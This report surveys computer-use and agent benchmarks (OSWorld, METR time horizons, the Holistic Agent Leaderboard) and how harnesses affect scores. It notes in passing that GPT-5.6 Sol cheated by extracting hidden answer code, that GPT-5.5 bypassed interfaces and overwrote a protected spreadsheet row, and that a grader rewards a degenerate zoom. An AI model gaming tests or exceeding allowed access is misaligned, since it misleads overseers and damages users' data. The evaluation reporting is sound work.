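Early scores on OSWorld rose quickly. OpenAI's model reached 38.1% in January 2025, as Harshit (2025) reported for the trade site Convergence India. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 matches flagship AI performance at one-fifth the cost* gives 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, almost double the October 2024 score.

In July 2025, the XLANG Lab corrected many of the tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 36% on the new version, up eight points, and OpenAI's model scored about 31%, down seven. The scores moved because the tasks and test conditions had changed, not the models. People continued to call both versions OSWorld, and in February 2026 Anthropic had to amend its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 to specify which version it meant.

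Scores on the corrected version are easier to compare. The table uses Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Yutori sells its own computer-use agent. In every row, the model worked from screenshots, with no accessibility tree and no separate tool for running code. A step is one round of looking at the screen and acting.

| Model | Date of result | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
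|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | July 2025 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | July 2025 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | – | – | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | – | – | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | – | – | 86.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two means little. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed has the highest verified score, 90.2%, and that agent can also run code. Alibaba claims 86.1% for its Qwen3.8-Max, according to a list kept by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser software for agents.

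All of these are above the human baseline, but that baseline is a low standard because it measures students' first attempts with unfamiliar software. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6, which roughly matched the baseline, still lagged behind the most skilled people.

### Models, harnesses or training on screens?

The harness is nearly constant across the last column of the table. The models had the same kinds of input and actions and the same limit of 100 steps, although each developer supplied its own instructions and tool definitions. Scores still rose by 50 points between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, so most of the progress since 2025 must have come from the models, including any training they had on screens.

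The number of steps a model is allowed is part of the harness, and it mattered more for the newer models. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost five points from going beyond 50 steps, while Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 gained nothing, since a weak model that is stuck after 50 steps usually doesn't recover with more.

The 2025 results look very different when the model is held fixed. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own, and 51.0%, 53.1% and 56.0% in three harnesses from other groups with the same 100-step limit. Its score more than doubled in each harness, presumably because o3 could work out what to do on many tasks but failed to carry it out on the screen. Some of the gain came from training a second model rather than from software, because one of the harnesses included Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find the spot on the screen that o3 had described in words.

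This lead lasted about two months. Agent S2.5, the best of the three harnesses, appeared on the leaderboard at the end of July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, was the first model to beat it without a harness. The lead was longer for Agent S3, a harness that scored 69.9% with GPT-5 in early October 2025 by attempting each task ten times and choosing the best attempt. No model is known to have beaten that score without a harness until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four months later. With a single attempt at each task, Agent S3 scored 62.6%, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 without a harness.

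For 2026, the best comparison is Sonnet 4.6, which scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer. In the formula for a level effect, *a* is therefore 9.4 points. Anthropic's Sonnet models improved from 35.6% to 72.1% in the year to February 2026, so *g* was about three points a month, and the harness was worth roughly three months of model progress. o3 gained more, 33 points, but it also had more room to improve. Agent S2.5 eliminated 43% of o3's failures, and Pointer's harness eliminated 34% of Sonnet 4.6's.

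The choice between good harnesses also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 66.0% to 76.3% in four harnesses that each made one attempt per task.

All these lead times are measured against published models. Companies have models in testing months before release and don't submit every model to the leaderboard, so the harnesses may not have been ahead of what companies already had in-house. The harnesses probably gained two to four months at most.

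Training on screens is the hardest of the three to isolate, because companies rarely release a model in two versions, one with such training and one without. Open models make the comparison possible. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model that can read images, scored 3.9% on OSWorld-Verified. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere trained the same model further on recordings of people using computers, and the resulting model, OpenCUA-32B, scored 34.8%. An unfamiliar action format may have lowered the original model's score, as it did for the models in *DCAS*, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 31-point difference.

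Better input helped some models and not others. When Xie and colleagues added the accessibility tree to screenshots in 2024, GPT-4V's score rose from 5.26% to 12.17%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 5.40% to 5.10%. Screenshots alone gave the worst results at the time, but Xie and colleagues expected them to work best in the long run, because many programs have no usable accessibility tree. They were right, since every model in the table works from screenshots alone.

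### How much of OSWorld needs a screen?

A high score on OSWorld only partly reflects skill at pointing and clicking. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, went through every task and found that about 15% need only a command line. One of them requires the agent to force a frozen program to quit, and the request mentions the command line. In another 30%, a short program can replace much of the clicking. For example, an agent can use a few lines of Python to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet, which a person would do by hand.

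The scripts inspect only the final state, so they give the same credit whether an agent clicks or runs code. Epoch found that agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than agents that could only click. Pointer's harness has such a tool, so some of its nine points may come from code rather than from using the screen. Even the scores in the table don't measure clicking alone. Epoch found that Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python packages for spreadsheets during a test in which it had no code tool.

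A model could score 44%, as Sonnet 4 did in 2025, by solving only tasks from the 45% that rely heavily on code. To score 86%, as Fable 5 did, a model that solved all of those would also have to solve about three-quarters of the remaining tasks, which really need the screen. Better programming could therefore explain most of the early rise in scores, but not most of the later rise.

Epoch also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, such as a wrong answer in the marking script. Another 10% or so depend on live websites, which can change. Many instructions were so ambiguous that the hardest part was guessing what the writer meant. Agents now score close to 90% on OSWorld-Verified, so the benchmark is of little further use for comparing them.

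### Practice environments

The same kind of machine that tests a model can also train it. Xie and colleagues built OSWorld for both purposes and described each task in the standard notation for learning by trial and error:

(S, O, A, T, R)

Here S is the set of states the computer can be in, O is what the agent observes, and A is the set of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. T describes how the computer responds to an action. R is the reward, a number from 0 to 1 that the marking script gives at the end.

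Reinforcement learning in such an environment repeats four steps:

1. The software resets the virtual machine and opens the files for a task.
2. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot, and acts until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps.
3. The script checks the final state and gives a reward.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely.

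In a common method, the model attempts each task several times and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and the training program pushes the model towards the successful attempts and away from the failed ones. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

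A model learns only from practice tasks that it sometimes but not always gets right, so people have to build harder ones as it improves. The fourth link depends on this steady supply of new tasks, and so far companies and universities have had good reasons to provide it.

Building environments for computer-use agents takes a lot of labour. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours on their 369 tasks, or nearly five hours each. Real websites are a particular problem because they change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't be reset to an earlier state. For OSWorld 2.0, the XLANG Lab therefore wrote its own copies of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal. It publicly released these copies along with the tasks and recordings of agents at work. The lab made this material to measure what agents can do, but a company could also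 train agents on it or copy its design.

The marking scripts need as much care as the websites. One OSWorld task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet whose cells are too big to work with. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. This is a small error in a test, but training with the same script would teach the model that such a result is fine.

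Developers have widely adopted this kind of training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its 2025 model to use buttons, menus and text fields. Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained a model of only nine billion parameters using software that can run thousands of virtual desktops at once. The model scored 48.0% in September 2025, a few points above Claude Sonnet 4, although it could also run code. In April 2026, the French firm H Company reached 80.4% with a specialised model of 35 billion parameters that worked from screenshots alone, eight points above Sonnet 4.6's score a month earlier.

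How far the training carries over to unfamiliar programs is less certain. Anthropic's experience with the calculator and the text editor suggests it carries over well. Epoch cites research in which adding training on a second operating system improved results on the first, but training on one system was still a poor substitute for training on the other.

In this way, models learn to do work that their tooling used to do for them. In 2025, o3 needed a second network to work out where to click. Newer models can do this themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a crowded screen. When a harness makes up for a weakness, developers also learn which weakness to train away next.

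### OSWorld 2.0 and its two kinds of score

OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, when the best models were already scoring around 80% on the older test. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim.

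The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that computer use more than tripled in quality over the summer.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The 20.6% counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so the gap on the same measure is at most 18 points. The two partial scores still aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI used a newer release of the test from August, included only the tasks that work without internet access, and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort.

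The two scores can be far apart because a single mistake can fail a whole task. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only 0.95²⁷, or 25%, of the tasks. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the gap smaller. Opus 4.8 passed about 43% of the checkpoints on the tasks it failed to complete, as calculated from its two scores.

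Both kinds of score have risen since June. The table's scores come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which combines results from the test's creators, other groups and the companies themselves.

| Agent | Partial score | Fully completed | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The test's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the test |
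| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google; offline tasks, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI; offline tasks |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic; changed some tasks and the marking |

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that Astra fully completed, but around 30% would be plausible. Sai, which had almost the same partial score, fully completed 28%, and Muse Spark fully completed 32% with a lower partial score. A result of about 30% would still be a clear advance on June. Fable 5.1's 41.7% might be a larger advance, but Anthropic changed the tasks and marking, so it is impossible to tell.

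Trackers add to the confusion by reporting different measures. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, while Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts full completions. A language model judges about a tenth of the points, and the choice of model also varies. The test's original evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic used Opus 4.8. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a harness around Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, used that model as the agent, the judge and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions.

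The harness affects scores here too. When the XLANG Lab let Opus 4.7 make several tool calls per step instead of one, full completions rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, or about five more tasks. Opus 4.8 completed about two more tasks with the same change. The step limit can also change how models compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but 49% for both at 500 steps. GPT-5.5 made several calls per step and Opus 4.7 only one, which explains much of GPT-5.5's lead at 150 steps.

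The XLANG Lab found that agents could click and program well enough but failed because they lost track of the job. They forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and rarely checked the result. Some failures came from the screenshot loop. On one booking site, an advertisement drifted across the page, and its close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

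The lab concluded that further progress depends less on larger models or longer runs than on agents that can follow a changing screen, remember the state of a task and fix their own mistakes. Within about two months, Opus 5 completed 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8, with the same step limit and the same ability to make several calls at once. If Snorkel's test conditions were otherwise similar, the newer model solved a good part of the problem without a new kind of harness, although some of it seems like work for harness builders.

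### What the screen adds to a command line

Almost every organisation has programs that are hard to automate because they predate modern programming interfaces. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for computer use. Automating each of these programs used to require a custom connector, but an agent that can use a screen needs none. It also needs none for websites that offer no interface for other software, or for sign-up pages that assume a person is filling them in. Some work is also visual, such as editing a video or checking the layout of a page.

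Agents often avoid the screen when they have a choice. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. Opus 4.7 spent 37% of its effort on these and 37% on the screen. Bypassing the screen is fast, but it can go wrong in ways that a person using the screen would notice. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. In about a third of their runs, the two models bypassed the interface that a user would see, sometimes to get information the application kept hidden.

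Better screen tools do very little directly for AI research or for finding and exploiting software flaws. An agent can write code and run experiments from a command line, and finding a flaw in a program and writing an attack on it also mostly involves working with text. Anthropic's 2024 view that computer use makes existing skills easier to apply still seems right for both capabilities.

Using the screen matters more for dangers that depend on access to things made for people. Fraud and mass manipulation require accounts on sites that try to block automated visitors. Kinniment and colleagues worried about agents that earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves. Such agents would probably have to open an account or get through a payment page at some point. In 2024, Anthropic steered Claude away from activities that need this kind of access, such as registering domains and using government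 websites. Screen use could also matter for old software that runs machinery or laboratory equipment, if the software can be reached only through its screen.

Current scores are weak evidence of how well agents would do at fraud. The XLANG Lab built its copies of websites partly because real sites block automated visitors, so the test leaves out an obstacle that a fraudulent agent would meet constantly. The models of June 2026 also still couldn't complete long tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed more than a fifth of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

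## METR's tests of one model in different harnesses

On OSWorld, a good harness gave a model a lead of two to four months, mostly on office work. METR has made similar comparisons on tasks that agents do mainly from a command line, such as programming, repairing servers and training models. Some of these tasks are closer to dangerous capabilities, and the harness made less difference to them. METR's two main tests date from March 2024, with GPT-4, and February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

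### GPT-4 in four harnesses

In 2024, METR set out to estimate a safety margin for AI models. A model that passes a safety test may become more dangerous before the next one if its developer, or someone who steals its weights, improves it. METR measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and then how much more METR itself could improve it with a modest effort.

METR used four harnesses, which roughly followed the development of its agents over the previous year:

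- The basic harness had a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for running Python programs.
- The second used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests.
- The third added tools for editing files, browsing the web, viewing images and structured reasoning. It also had better prompts and broke down less often.
- The fourth had the model propose eight actions at every step and ran the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the same model, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

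The 195 tasks included solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers, copying a small web game and answering difficult science questions that the agent could research online. METR chose tasks of moderate difficulty that it hadn't used while developing its agents. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agents had stopped improving by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

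GPT-4 without post-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks in the basic harness. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30% in the same harness and 38% in the most complex one. By METR's count, post-training added 26 points, about 76% of the total gain, and METR's own work on the harness added 8.

METR also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in the most complex harness. Replacing it with GPT-4 raised the score by about as much as post-training had, so METR's harness improvements raised the score roughly a third as much as changing the model did.

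METR reports that the eight-point gain was not statistically significant, and each of the two scores had a margin of error of six points. If those errors were independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. Some of the gain also came from training the reward model, which isn't strictly tooling. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without post-training. A better prompt might have raised that model's score above 5% and reduced the share of the improvement due to post-training.

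METR also tested the same model in two open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, a software library for building agents. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic harness. The LangChain agent did very badly until METR added its own code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long. Small faults like these in a harness can evidently ruin a model's performance, and fixing them may help more than any clever design.

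The tasks provide little evidence about danger because question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score, while hacking made up 2% and machine-learning research 1%. METR thought there might be more room for easy improvement in dangerous skills, since these may be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do. On the other hand, METR had dropped some groups of tasks on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength.

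### The same gains in units of training compute

Three months earlier, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results and found gains that look much larger. It covered ways of improving a model after its first training run, including tools, prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning. Most of them raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) would have. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

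They called their measure the compute-equivalent gain:

C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model that receives the improvement, and C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that reaches the same score without the improvement. This puts gains on mathematics and programming tests in the same unit.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is LATS, a harness that searches a tree of possible actions, tests the code it writes and reflects on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in this harness beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 had only a few solved examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to answer each problem.

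GPT-4 scored about 26 points higher than GPT-3.5 on METR's tasks and took ten times the compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, METR's eight-point gain is roughly equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(8/26), or about two.

Much of the difference between two and more than ten comes from the different starting points. In the LATS comparison, GPT-4 had no harness and couldn't run its code, so that figure includes the benefit of having tools at all. METR's basic harness could already run code. LATS also relies on feedback on repeated submissions, which METR's tasks don't allow, so METR left it out of the experiment.

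The measure can also produce a huge number when larger models barely improve on a test. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler harness. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 15 points in another experiment, so Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400, and warned that it was very uncertain. If the models had been 30 points apart, the same harness improvement would have counted as a gain of about 20.

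The review also covers much that METR counted as post-training. Its largest figures include a gain of over 3,900 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. That gain was in people's preference between answers, which OpenAI had trained the model to improve, and there was no gain on many other language tests.

Davidson and colleagues recognised that their measure works poorly for agents. A model without a harness can't browse the web or run a program, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can. They recommended comparing different agent designs on the same tasks, which METR did soon afterwards.

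They also warned that rules for large training runs would not cover these cheap improvements, which many more people can make. They proposed a safety buffer, in which a developer takes precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. METR's figures suggest that the buffer needs to be much larger against people who can retrain a model than against people who can only build tools around it.

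### Time horizons

By 2026, METR was reporting agents' abilities as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

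For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the length of a task and *h* for the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. In METR's 2025 measurements, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 26 minutes. Those two figures give a *β* of about 0.83, and a chance of about 26% on an eight-hour task.

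These are averages over different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, treats the whole curve of success rate against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% point. This matters when comparing harnesses, because a model could have the same 50% time horizon in two harnesses but be more reliable on short tasks in one of them.

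### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

METR takes most of its measurements in two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Some people suspected that this underrated the models, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this by comparing Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with METR's existing measurement of it in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the existing measurement in Triframe.

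| Harness | How it chooses the next action | Models it was designed for |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats | Any |
| Triframe | One copy of the model advises, several propose actions and several rate them; only the top-rated action runs | Reasoning models, at first OpenAI's o1-preview |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files and much longer instructions | OpenAI's |
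| Claude Code | A simple loop that can start helper agents to search code or plan, also with long instructions | Anthropic's |

Neither company's harness was clearly better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

Bootstrap samples show how much a result depends on which tasks the test includes. In the simplest version, a computer draws tasks at random from the full set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many tasks as the full set contains. Some tasks then appear more than once and others not at all. METR's current set has 228 tasks, so a typical sample would contain about 144 different ones. The computer works out the time horizon in each harness on that sample, records which is longer, and repeats the process many times.

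Claude Code's 50.7% is about what a coin toss would give. Codex lost to Triframe in most samples, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but Codex would have to win less than 2.5% of samples for the difference to be significant in a conventional two-sided test. Neither percentage measures the size of a difference. One harness could win almost every sample by a few minutes, or win half by large margins and lose the rest by similar margins. Resampling the tasks also doesn't test whether they resemble real work or whether the harnesses were running properly.

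A useful improvement could therefore have gone unnoticed. If the time horizon doubles every *D* days and a harness multiplies it by *r*, the harness is worth

D × log₂ r

days of model progress. This is the equivalent of *a/g* for a quantity that grows exponentially. METR (2026) estimated *D* at 131 days for models released since 2023. A harness that lengthened the time horizon by a quarter would then be worth about 42 days, and one that doubled it would be worth 131.

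### Users, budgets and unfamiliar workflows

People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, such as saving its changes to the project's version history, even though there was no user to respond. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic suspected that it was too focused on completing the items on its list.

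Both harnesses might do better than they did in the test if a person were there to object. This seriously limits what the test can show about how much they help a programmer, or a hacker who supervises the agent. It matters less for an agent that spreads or attacks without supervision, because that agent would work alone, as in the test.

Jurkovic checked whether the agents had run out of tokens. In every harness, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit, so he repeated that test with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

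The software that connected the two harnesses to METR's tests also had problems. Some requests to the models timed out, and the scoring program rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so Jurkovic rescored those answers. He thought a few small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might still moderately improve the agents' results.

For each model, METR compared the company's harness with the better of its own two harnesses, which preliminary measurements suggested was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. This choice gave METR's harnesses a small advantage.

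Another objection is that GPT-5 was the wrong model to test in Codex, because OpenAI also had a version called GPT-5-Codex. Jurkovic accepted that this version might do much better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a gain somewhat short of doubling would equal months of progress.

An earlier result makes a gain of that size less likely. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model that OpenAI had built for Codex, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness. In Codex, the estimate was below one hour. METR couldn't run the same tasks in both harnesses, but it expected the model to do worse in Codex in a direct comparison too. It suspected Codex was designed for slightly different workflows. A loss that large probably comes from such a mismatch, and is poor evidence about how well Codex works for programmers.

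In the same investigation, METR tried a simple harness that automatically shortened the agent's history when it grew too long. It also seemed to do worse than the usual harness, which METR had spent much more time on. Informal tests of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had shown no major improvement either.

### Newer models

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are now well behind the frontier, and METR's *Notes*, the series in which Jurkovic's test appeared, list no newer comparison of this kind. Before it measures a new model, METR still uses a small set of practice tasks to choose between ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses, and fixes any obvious faults. This suggests that the choice of harness can matter.

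Cheating has also made the newest models difficult to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in that harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

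METR considered neither figure reliable, and a gap that large would hide a modest difference between two harnesses. METR also thought that the prompts in a harness could affect how often a model cheats, so a change in wording could alter a score without changing the agent's skill.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models, using a different kind of task. It compared three harnesses across five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. One harness was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting.

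Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher on the harder questions with the best harness than with the worst. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. On these questions, Opus gained more from the structured harnesses than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

The 28-point gap excludes runs with a software fault that mostly affected the two structured harnesses. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to limit costs, so a harness that made them plan may have replaced planning they would normally do themselves. METR tested GPT-5, a reasoning model, so its harnesses had less to add.

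The ReAct agent also had different tools (a web browser, where the other two had a search tool and a text editor), so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work. Still, the study is a reason not to apply METR's result to every task and model. Comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models in several harnesses, and on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 have also found larger effects than METR did.

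METR's tests support only the conclusion that a more elaborate general-purpose harness adds little on self-contained tasks like METR's once a developer has trained the model to act as an agent. They can't show that tools add little, because every harness tested had a command line, and Brilliantov and colleagues found a large gain from basic tools of that kind. But GPT-4 without post-training also had a command line in METR's 2024 test, and it succeeded on only 5% of the tasks. The same tools became useful only after OpenAI post-trained the model.

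## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: how scores and costs vary with the harness

In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the AI companies' own harnesses did no better than METR's. Results vary much more between harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that tests agents on many kinds of work. HAL also publishes the cost of each run, which matters for risk because a harness can make a dangerous skill affordable to more people without making the agent more skilful.

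*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The agents repaired software, used shopping websites, reproduced scientific results and dealt with airline customers. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, which is the sort of measurement Cotra had wanted to pay for.

Most of the benchmarks have a specialist harness, with prompts and tools designed for that kind of task. On some of them, HAL also runs a generalist harness, which has the same set-up on every benchmark and in which the model acts only by writing Python code. When both harnesses used the same model, the specialist harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist harness was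 cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

Some of the cost differences are large. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, running GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their scores were two points apart. The models also differed, so the cost gap can't be attributed to the harness alone. Claude models did better in the expensive harness, and OpenAI's models did better in the cheaper one.

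### A hundredfold difference in cost

In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's published results for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed level of performance about tenfold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold saving equals about two years of algorithmic progress.

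This comparison lets the model vary along with the harness. For each harness, Kapoor and colleagues plotted the best accuracy available at each cost, whichever model achieved it, so a cheap model in a specialist harness can match an expensive model in the generalist one. That probably explains much of the saving, since they found that a given model usually cost more to run in the specialist harness. Someone who only wants the job done still saves the money, but it would be much more surprising if a harness made the same model a hundred times cheaper to run.

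The two-year speedup also applies only to how soon agents' existing skills become cheap, not to how soon agents gain new ones.

Some harnesses help every model tested, while others help some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, a harness in which the model debugs its own programs made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a specialist research harness improved some models and made others worse. Gundlach and colleagues compared the ranking of models on GAIA with and without the specialist harness, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. It was 0.17, so (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 58%, of pairs kept their order. Most improvements in AI algorithms help nearly every model, so a developer can adopt them with more confidence than a new harness.

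*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compares 64 pairs of results, mostly from HAL, in which the same model ran in two harnesses. The median gap was 16 points. The largest was on programming tasks, where OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored 6% in one harness and 54% in the other. The median probably overstates the typical effect. Donahue ignored the direction of each gap, so random differences between single runs raise the median, and for some benchmarks he compared each model's lowest-scoring harness with its highest-scoring one.

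### Do harnesses explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues also concluded that harnesses explain more of the variation in HAL's results than models do. Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their direction. It began by converting each score *p* into its logit:

ln(p / (1 − p))

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

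The cost of a run and the benchmark together predicted about half of the variation in the logits (an adjusted R² of 0.519, where 1 means perfect prediction and the adjustment penalises extra variables). Adding the name of the model improved the prediction, but adding the name of the harness instead improved it more.

However, the method gives harnesses an advantage. Most specialist harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit a separate gain for the specialist harness on each benchmark. But each model gets a single term for all benchmarks, so the regression can't reflect that a model may be good at programming and bad at using websites. Better models also tend to cost more, so the cost term may absorb some of the difference between models.

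The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which for most comparisons was HAL's generalist harness. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the other harnesses would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. A stronger baseline would have made them look less impressive. The variance explained reflects the particular mix of good and bad harnesses in the data, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to spend the next month working on the harness or the model.

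Specialist harnesses may also fit their benchmarks too closely to be much use elsewhere. In an extreme case, Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt in a harness for the airline benchmark included examples from the test itself. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they then excluded.

Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to tell whether harnesses have been improving. Donahue fitted a trend and found that the gap between harnesses grew by 2.6 points a year. But the models in his data date only from April 2024 to October 2025, and the mix of benchmarks and harnesses changed over that period, so the trend is weak evidence about whether better harnesses are still to come.

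### CORE-Bench and its corrections

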